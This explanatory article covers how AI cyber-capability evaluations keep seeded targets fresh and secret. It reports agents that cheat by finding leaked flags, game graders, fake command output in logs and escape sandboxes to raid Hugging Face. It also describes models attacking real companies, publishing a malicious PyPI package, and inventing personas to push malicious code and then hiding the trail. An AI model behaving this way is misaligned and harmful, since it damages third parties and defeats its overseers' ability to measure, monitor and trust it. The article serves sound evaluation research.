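# Fresh and sequestered seeded targets in AI security evaluations

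## What a seeded target is and what can go wrong with it

A security evaluation of an AI agent tests how well the agent can break into computer systems. An *agent* here is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps on its own. Evaluators give the agent a *target* to attack, which may be a program, a machine or a network, and check how far it got. Often they plant a security flaw in the target beforehand, which makes it a *seeded target*. The main advantage of a seeded target is that the evaluators know what the flaw is, so they can tell a success from a failure and know that success is possible.

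Planting a flaw also means that a secret answer exists before the agent starts work. An agent that gets hold of this answer can pass the test without any hacking skill. An agent instructed to attack may also attack something outside the test and harm real people. Evaluators try to prevent both failures by building new targets, hiding both the targets and their answers, and destroying or retiring the targets after use.

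### What the tests measure, and why the safeguards are off

These tests are a type of dangerous-capability evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such evaluations as testing what a model can accomplish itself or enable someone else to accomplish. Whether the model behaves as its developers intended is a separate question, because a model that helps a criminal on request is dangerous without being misaligned.

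Developers use the answer to help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that every member of that industry body has published a framework with capability thresholds, and that assessments help to determine whether a model has reached one. The "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) depends partly on *zero-days*, which are vulnerabilities in real software that its maintainers do not yet know about. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert judgement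 that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this threshold, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. If a score overstates or understates a model's capability, the developer may therefore hold the model back needlessly or release a dangerous one.

Developers usually release their models behind classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Evaluators often switch these off when testing capability. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 exploitation tasks, reports results for GPT-5.5 with and without them. OpenAI's default filters blocked the model before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got past reconnaissance. With the filters off, it produced working attacks on the intended flaw in 120 tasks. Testing only the filtered model would therefore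 have shown almost nothing about what the model itself could do. Switching off the filters does not remove the reluctance a model acquired in training, however, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times.

Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with released models. Its earlier post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that this practice is safe only if the evaluators contain the test properly.

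### The usual forms

The simplest form is the capture-the-flag task, which evaluators took from security education and competitions. In the version Anthropic describes, the model receives a fictional scenario and is told that a secret, the *flag*, is on another machine on the network. The model must break in and retrieve the flag by any method. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of how agents respond to deceptive material planted in such tasks, says the format is popular because success can be tested objectively and evaluators can give the same challenge to many agents and repeat it. It also acknowledges that flags are artificial and that the challenges are puzzles with no production system behind them.

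The agent's freedom to choose its method has limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that each AISI task has a defined *scope*, meaning the systems the agent may touch and the actions it may take. AISI counts any step outside the scope, or against an explicit rule, as cheating. For example, OpenAI (2026) reports that the instructions for one AISI exercise identified the networks the agent could attack and listed several systems it could not.

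Other tests use an old version of real software, from before its maintainers fixed a known vulnerability. The evaluators ask the agent to trigger the vulnerability or turn it into an attack. A *proof of vulnerability* is an input that triggers the vulnerability, for instance by crashing the program. An exploit also gains the attacker something, such as the power to run commands on the machine. Wang and colleagues give the agent the proof of vulnerability at the start and ask for the exploit.

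A *cyber range* is a larger target, a simulated network of several machines built for practising or testing attacks. AISI describes its ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into chains, so that each successful step makes the next one possible. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of this type, argues that tests of vulnerability reproduction leave out much of what an intruder does, such as moving from one compromised machine to its neighbours. Ranges have gaps too, and when AISI described its ranges, they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

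The forms overlap. The AISI exercise that OpenAI describes was a range of three connected environments with a flag at the end.

### A web shop with one missing check

Suppose some evaluators want to build a seeded target that tests whether an agent can notice a missing permission check. They start with a working web shop, where a logged-in customer can open an invoice at an address that ends in the order number. Before showing the invoice, the server checks that the order belongs to that customer. The evaluators delete this check, so any customer can read anyone's invoice by changing the number in the address. They then place an order in the shop manager's name and store a long random string in the database as its delivery note. This string is the flag, and retrieving it will count as proof of a successful attack.

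Next they write a *reference exploit*, a working attack that shows the task has a solution. It is a ten-line script that logs in as an ordinary customer, requests the manager's invoice and prints the flag. They run it on the altered shop, where it should succeed, and on the original, where it should fail. They also confirm that logging in, ordering and paying still work. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) imposed the same two conditions on flaws they planted in real C and C++ projects: the altered program must pass all its existing tests, and the proof of vulnerability must work on the altered program but not on the clean one. They reason that a real vulnerability lies dormant in normal use, which is how it survives testing and review.

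The agent then receives the address of the shop, a customer's login, and instructions to find the string in the manager's order and to attack nothing except the shop. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) generates business web applications with authorization flaws much like the shop's, and starts the agent from a similar position, with a web address and a low-privilege account. When the agent submits a string, a small program called the grader compares it with the flag and records a pass or a fail. In both the example and *VAST*, the agent's own account of its success does not affect the result.

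A correct flag shows that the agent got the secret, but not how. The agent might have guessed the manager's password and never noticed the missing check. This happens often with real software. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the flaw that the task was about. The benchmark therefore has a second stage, in which another AI agent reads the record of the run and judges which flaw the attacker used.

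After the run, the evaluators save their records and delete the shop, its database and the flag. For the next run they build another shop with a new flag, and they may leave the check out of the returns form this time.

The *answer key* is everything that would give the task away: the flag, the reference exploit, the address that triggers the flaw, the patch that restores the check, any write-up, and the grader's code. Wan distinguishes between what the evaluator withholds from the agent and secrets, such as credentials, that the flaw is supposed to reveal and the agent may obtain by exploiting it. Whether a secret has leaked depends on how the agent got it. In the web shop, the agent may take a string from the database through the missing check, but the same string is a leak if it comes from the grader's settings file. *Answer leakage* occurs when a solution, or part of one, reaches the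 agent by a route other than solving the task. *Contamination* is leakage through training data that included the task or its solution.

### Seeded, ephemeral, sequestered

Three properties of a target like the web shop are easy to confuse, though none implies the others. The shop is *seeded* because the evaluators planted a known vulnerability in it. It is *ephemeral* because they created it for one run and destroyed it afterwards, though a target that lasts for one round of testing also qualifies. It is *sequestered* if they keep it and its answers where the agent can't reach them, and where they can't enter its training data, except through the test itself.

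A seeded target can be entirely public. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, maintains Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for training, demonstrations and capture-the-flag events. The OWASP guide to the shop includes an appendix of challenge solutions, which is useful for teaching. An evaluator could make a private copy of Juice Shop ephemeral by wiping it within hours, but the solutions may already have been in the model's training data. Replacing the flags would stop the agent from reciting old ones but would not remove what the model had learned about the flaws.

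A secret target can be reused for years. For example, evaluators could keep the invented shop on a private server and run every new model against it, with the same missing check each time. The shop would then be seeded and sequestered but not ephemeral. Evaluators have good reasons to reuse a target, mainly that it lets them compare models. AISI tested models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview on the same 32-step range, a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", and could plot their progress on one chart because the steps were the same. But each run of a reused target produces another record that may contain a solution, and that record has to be kept secret too.

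Even a brand new target doesn't protect the score if the agent can read the answer. For example, the evaluators might build the shop an hour before the test, with a flag that has never existed before, but their build script copies the reference exploit to a shared server that the agent's machine can read. The shop is then seeded and ephemeral but not sequestered. The server may also belong to someone other than the evaluators. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had taken test solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

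### Targets that nobody seeded

Many security evaluations plant no vulnerabilities. Sets of real software with known flaws, such as ExploitGym, take their vulnerabilities from the public record, which may also contain the answers. The extent of this problem varies. Wang and colleagues point out that complete exploits for most of their tasks are not widely available, which limits contamination. Lbath and colleagues observe that such collections can grow only as fast as people discover and disclose flaws. By planting flaws instead, they produced 1,034 validated vulnerabilities across 80 projects for a collection built to train agents.

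Real software with no planted flaw is a harder test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results on FrontierCyber, where the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with a definite objective but no known path to it. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. When a challenge requires a new vulnerability, no answer key exists at the start, so none can leak. Some challenges can also be solved with a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration, and public information could help with those. When the model fails, the evaluators may not know whether anyone could have succeeded. A success leaves them with a working attack on software that other people are using.

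A network built for testing does not have to be seeded. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that has no intentionally planted route to compromise and whose design went through a security review. Both models solved it.

### The case for fresh and secret targets

The argument for making seeded targets fresh and keeping them secret has three premises:

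1. A score is evidence of skill only if the answer was not available to the agent in some other way.
2. An attack is harmless only if everything that the agent can reach belongs to the test.
3. Reusing a target, or exposing it or its answers, makes both of these conditions less likely to hold.

If they are right, evaluators who want a meaningful score and a harmless test have reason to build new targets, keep the targets and their answers out of reach, and destroy or retire the targets after use.

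The condition on skill is a special case of protocol validity, a term from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Under protocol validity, a score supports a claim about a capability only when the test keeps that capability necessary for success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) has a similar requirement, that success at the task be equivalent to having the capability, and a second one, that a positive grade be equivalent to success at the task. A leaked flag violates the first requirement, and a grader that accepts an empty answer violates the second.

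Shao and colleagues also give a way to put a number on the damage. They define the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score that the agent obtained through the shortcut and S_intended is its score on the same task without it. If an agent passes nine of ten web shops when it can read the answer key and four of ten when it cannot, the gap is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. In the paired comparisons that Shao and colleagues were able to make, it ran from 0.45 to 1.00. They add a qualification that softens the premise somewhat. An exposed file does not spoil a run in which the agent never used it, so an evaluator who has the full record of the run may be able to rescue the score. The reverse also holds: an agent can break no rule at all, merely searching the web where the test permits it, and still produce a score that means little.

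The condition on harm is needed because evaluators have told the agent to attack and have often removed the filters that would stop it, so the boundary of the test is the main protection against harm. AISI's *Incident Report*, which concerns agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test in July 2026, concludes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. Read literally, the condition is very demanding, because even a server from which the agent downloads ordinary software packages has to count as part of the test or stay out of reach.

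The premise about reuse and exposure is much better supported for skill than for harm. Every additional run, write-up or shared copy gives an answer another way to leak, and an answer is hard to remove once it has entered a model's training data. The connection with harm is less direct. An answer stored on an outside system gives the agent a motive to break into that system, as the Hugging Face case suggests, and the next agent may be able to use whatever an earlier run left behind, such as an account or a password. But a new web shop on an open network is no safer than one built three years ago. Isolation therefore has to provide most of the protection against attacks on real systems, and freshness can help only a little.

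## How answers reach the agent

Answers leak to agents by six main routes. The agent may remember the answer from training, find it on the web, read it in the version history of the task's code, or open a file or grading program that contains it. It may also read notes from another run, or steal the answer from where it is stored. Each route needs its own remedy. For example, blocking web access doesn't stop an agent from recalling a flag it memorised in training.

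Researchers have measured most of these routes, but their percentages are hard to compare. Some count all runs and others only successful ones, and some count failed attempts.

### Memory from training

The figure people quote for contamination is about 14%. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a frontier model's solution-leakage rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from the picoCTF competition. *SWE-Test* cites *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated penetration testing. That survey credits *EnIGMA* (Abramovich and colleagues, 2025), a study of an agent with the same name.

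The exact figure is 14.1%, for a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Abramovich and colleagues noticed that this model sometimes "soliloquized", meaning it wrote out thoughts, commands and imagined results in one reply without running anything. The imagined results could include the real flag. According to Peng and colleagues, soliloquies affected 38.4% of the model's runs on InterCode-CTF. They suggest that the benchmark's age may explain the leakage, since old tasks have had longer to enter training data. The 14.1% figure therefore shows that contamination happens, but it does not reliably indicate how often a current model will recall a flag from a newer test.

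More recent evidence suggests that outright recall is rare. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks and traced where each flag first appeared in the run's record. Recall and outside lookup together accounted for only 17 of the 1,056 recovered flags. In one InterCode-CTF run, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed to examine, but called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway.

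A model may also partly remember a solution, which is harder to detect. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested agents on new challenges from contests still in progress. The agents solved 6.3% of these, against 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, which collects challenges from 2017 to 2023. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. In a second experiment, the researchers told an agent not to use anything it already knew about the challenge, and its success rate on the old benchmark fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The drop suggests that recall had helped, but a model can't forget on request, and the instruction also told it to rely only on its own reasoning, which may have discouraged it from using legitimate methods.

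### Web search

Lee and colleagues also gave one agent a web search tool. The agent's success rate on NYU CTF Bench nearly doubled, from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source and 8 in which it followed a published write-up. In one run it installed the benchmark's public software package, which contains every flag, and printed the one it needed.

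The US standards institute NIST found much less of this. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and people checked each success the tool found. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the agent found a flag or walkthrough online. GPT-5 accounted for three of these successes and o3 for one.

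One likely reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues' agent began every task with a web search, while CAISI's agents had only general coding tools and had to think of searching themselves. The CAISI figures are also lower bounds and cover only models from 2025 and earlier. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. For instance, every model it checked tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but none guessed correctly.

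AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on its cyber tasks tried to cheat some of the time, often by searching the internet for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate counts attempts of every kind, whether or not they worked, so it is not comparable to the InterCode-CTF figure, which happens to be the same. When asked afterwards, the models AISI tested did not reliably admit what they had done.

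### Version history

Programmers usually keep code in a system such as Git, which records every change. If the evaluators delete the permission check from their web shop and leave the Git history in a folder that the agent can read, the agent can find the flaw just by looking up the latest change. Tests built from old versions of real software have a similar problem, because the history may continue past the version being tested and include the fix.

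CAISI looked for this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs. Claude Opus 4 sometimes read later changes in the code's history, but never the fix for the bug it was assigned. In two cases, o3 got a newer version of the code from the internet and copied from it, so CAISI reports a rate of at least 0.1%.

Low rates like these may not hold for the next model. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating*, a company blog post about ordinary programming tasks, reports that such behaviour was uncommon until the company tested Grok 4.5, when 20 of 30 implementations showed evidence of cheating. In the post's example, the agent noticed that the feature it had to write already existed elsewhere in the repository, and copied it. OpenAI reviewed the training of some of its own models and found that the vast majority of cheating involved answers from public websites or version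 history.

### Files and graders within reach

Sometimes the answer is already in the test environment. CAISI discovered that someone had left a Cybench flag in a configuration file and that agents had already found it. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and watching the outputs. The agent gained access to where the copy was stored and submitted it as its own work. It received full credit, so training reinforced the behaviour.

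Direct exposure may be the most common way answers reach the agent on public benchmarks. Milner and colleagues linked 72.9% of the recovered flags to an attack that the agent had carried out. In another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning that a human reviewer accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of these cases, about one in seven of all recovered flags, the flag was directly exposed to the agent, nearly nine times as many cases as recall and outside lookup combined. The unsupported share ranged across benchmarks from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench.

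AI judges assigned most of the labels, although security researchers who rechecked a sample mostly agreed with them. As the researchers acknowledge, a real exploit can look like a shortcut on very easy challenges. The same command may be legitimate analysis in one run and reveal the flag by luck in another, and a simple keyword detector could not distinguish the two. Even so, evaluators who worry only about training data are probably missing the larger source of leaked answers.

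An agent can also fool a grader without learning any answer, which CAISI calls "grader gaming". In one example, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server stop responding by using a particular vulnerability, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead, and the grader accepted the result. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded in ways like this, the highest rate in the review. Because no answers leaked in these runs, secrecy would not have prevented them, and the evaluators needed a better grader.

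### Notes from other runs

Evaluators often run hundreds of agents at once, and the agents may share a service even when each has its own machine. In May 2026, during training at OpenAI, an agent that was missing a file it needed left a note on an internal service for installing software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. OpenAI illustrated the kind of message it saw with a made-up note in which an agent offers its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19.

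OpenAI later measured this behaviour during part of one model's training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have had, rose sharply.

Notes can also outlast the run that produced them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. If an evaluator destroys each target after use but keeps the shared service, information may still pass from one run to the next.

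### Theft: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The best-documented case of theft began in July 2026, during a routine OpenAI test using ExploitGym, the set of exploitation tasks that Wang and colleagues built. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. The usual filters were off, and the test environment was meant to keep the agents away from the internet.

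Agents had already taken control of the package service in late June, during an earlier ExploitGym run. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, tightened its security and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The next day, agents left the test environment and reached the public internet. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. This was a reasonable guess, since Hugging Face hosts many benchmarks and the agents were already asking each other for evaluation material in its public repositories. In May, a training agent had searched the site for a missing file because it reasoned that its exercise might have come from there.

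Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories and rows from private datasets. They also took private files from CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. These included a 16 MB archive, which an agent encrypted and uploaded to a public dataset, and a 731 MB file from a user's account. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

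Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, published a notice on 16 July and contacted the FBI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

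OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs and then blocked the evaluation. It also cut back network access from its test machines. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It now accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

OpenAI describes the episode as cheating, with the agents looking for solutions online instead of solving their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) complicates this account. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, with Greenblatt on contract from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 records of individual runs.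 Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators found that the agents did not need to steal any flags because, within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates them and could produce the right one for any task. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, and many had tasks that could not be solved that way. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how to fool the scorer seems to have been the main motive, ahead of stealing answer keys.

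I would still call this answer theft in the broad sense, because grading code is part of the answer key and the agents took private benchmark files.

It was aimed more at how the grader worked than at the solutions, though, and it appears to have gained the agents nothing. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade, so a correct flag would have been enough. By 13 July the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer.

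The investigation also suggests that reading the record of a run may not be enough to salvage a suspect score. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had replaced the real output of some commands with fake output. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' account.

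### How leakage changes a score

A simple formula shows how much a leak can matter. Let p be the true solve rate, the share of tasks that the agent can solve by itself. Let l be the chance that it gets the answer some other way on a task it can't solve. Then

observed rate = p + (1 − p)l.

With illustrative values of p = 0.30 and l = 0.10, the agent solves 30 out of 100 tasks honestly. It gets leaked answers to a tenth of the other 70, which adds 7 and raises its score from 0.30 to 0.37. This increase of 0.07, equal to (1 − p)l, is the gap G that Shao and colleagues define.

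The same leak distorts a weak agent's score more than a strong one's. With l still at 0.10, an agent with a true rate of 0.05 scores 0.145, nearly three times its true rate, while an agent with a true rate of 0.90 scores 0.91. This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests, which are often meant to detect whether a model has begun to acquire a skill. Leakage can also reverse a ranking. An agent that solves 35% of tasks and never cheats would rank below the one in the example, which solves 30% but scores 37%.

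If evaluators knew l, they could correct the score using p = (observed rate − l)/(1 − l). But l is hard to measure. An agent may look up the answer to a task it could have solved anyway, so l is not simply the share of successes that came from a shortcut. For the same reason, the 16.2% of unsupported flags that Milner and colleagues found does not translate directly into an inflated score. Evaluators also cannot safely estimate l from easy tasks, because agents may cheat most when they are stuck. Of the tasks discussed on the OpenAI agents' message board, 93% had never been solved by any model.

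The best way to estimate l is to run the same agent with the route open and with it closed. The web search experiment by Lee and colleagues comes close to this. If the agent without search solved its 12.59% without using leaked answers, and search added only leaked answers, then l was about 0.13. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the agent may have memorized some solutions in training, and some of its searches may have returned useful information other than leaked answers.

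### When a search is part of the skill

Real attackers look things up too. Lee and colleagues point out that human players in capture-the-flag contests normally start with a web search, and nobody considers it cheating. Peng and colleagues found that agents needed well-maintained reference material to exploit publicly known vulnerabilities reliably. An evaluator who bans all searching may therefore underestimate what an agent could do for a criminal with an internet connection. AISI has allowed internet access in its cyber tests to measure the most that a model can do.

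CAISI rules out information that goes beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. This works well for bug fixing, because a programmer facing a new bug cannot copy a fix that has not been written yet. In security, evaluators must also decide which setting the test should imitate, and that depends on the claim that the score will be used to support.

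When an evaluation tests whether an agent can find vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, the agent may read manuals, programming guides and general articles about missing permission checks, as a human researcher would. But a page that describes the flaw in this particular target is leakage, even if the page is public, because it gives away what the agent is supposed to discover.

Suppose the claim is that an agent can break into a company that has not installed recent security updates. A real attacker would look up the published vulnerability and use any available attack code, so finding them is part of the skill. Material that exists only because of the test, such as the flag, a write-up of the challenge or the benchmark's own repository, still counts as leakage because it would not exist for a real company.

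Outside security, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, also distinguishes using public knowledge from copying an answer. It lets agents reuse public methods and code but treats returning a stored public answer as an exploit.

Some results support neither claim. In one run that Milner and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack. It found the organisers' write-up on GitHub and took the flag from there, which showed that it could search but did not involve breaking into anything.

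A freshly planted flaw makes it easier to tell whether an agent found the flaw itself or looked up the answer. For example, if evaluators built a web shop with a missing check this morning, nobody has written about that flaw yet, so they can let the agent search the web without giving it the answer.

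## How agents come to attack real systems

In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke through the barriers around their test. In the other cases that companies and AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026, the agents could already reach the internet. In several of these, the test's design led the agent toward an outsider. The agent had been told to attack, its intended target was hard to break into or had stopped working, and it came across a real system that fitted the test's scenario.

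After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, the model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model, and all occurred in tests built by Irregular. Every prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the model could reach the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

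### A company name that was already taken

One of Irregular's evaluations tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a company's production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that an invented company name does not belong to a real company or website. This time the check missed a little-known real domain that matched the name.

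Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target without success for about 1,800 actions, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name and a web application open to the internet. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. The same thing happened in three other runs, though the model acted less aggressively. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

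The name misled other companies' models too. OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test run by Irregular because the site had the same name as the fictional target. The model then found and used credentials for operating the site. Semafor reports that Meta's models also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular attributes all these incidents to a single scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

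Irregular points out that the instructions gave the target's internal addresses and that the vast majority of runs kept to them. By its count, such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a few short trial runs would probably have missed them.

### A package that nobody had registered

In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions for new developers to install a specific package from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. No package of that name existed on PyPI, so whoever registered the name first could decide what code the company's machines would run.

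Anthropic is unsure whether the scenario's designers intended this as the solution but considers it plausible. An attack of this kind needs a package registry, and the one the model could reach was the real PyPI. To publish there, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried to get money to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

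The malicious package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. The vendor did not resemble anything in the scenario, and the model had not known it existed. A package on a public registry can harm anyone who installs it, whereas a name collision exposes only one company.

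### A target that disappeared

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target because the test environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines in search of the target. It treated live machines near its old target as copies of the challenge meant for other contestants. It then broke into a company's application with well-known techniques, such as reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

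In September Anthropic disclosed a similar case from January, which its first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model determined that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

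A working way to end the task might have prevented much of this. Anthropic's researchers replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began at the point where the model lost its target, it gave up within four turns every time. When the replay began later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

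### Did the models know?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on those statements. It now finds two kinds of misalignment in the runs: reading evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing, and continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

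Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the company as having an arrangement with the organisers. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that nobody had. Forbidding access changed its behaviour more than evidence that the site was real. In replays, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing a years-old business barely changed this rate, but a banner on the site forbidding access reduced it to about 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

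Mythos 5's behavior was more troubling. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was on a simulated internet, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the run. In replays, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model much more likely to say so but did not significantly change its actions. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped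 it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays.

The research model at least investigated whether the internet was real, but after spending about 50,000 tokens (small chunks of text) on the question, it wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Its decision to stop was probably lucky, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company's name, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

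Stated beliefs like these can also keep AI monitors from flagging a model's actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half of them when researchers removed the reasoning.

Anthropic did most of this analysis itself. In September it announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR has also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied solely on the risk report, so it is not an independent check on the incidents.

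### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In late July, it compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

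In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left public notes inviting other agents to reuse its accounts. In a similar case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public.

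AISI noticed the activity when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found that no real-world harm resulted, but admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on the vigilance of the people targeted.

A misconfigured prompt was part of the cause. In a number of runs, it led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the scope. But some agents with the right instructions behaved the same way.

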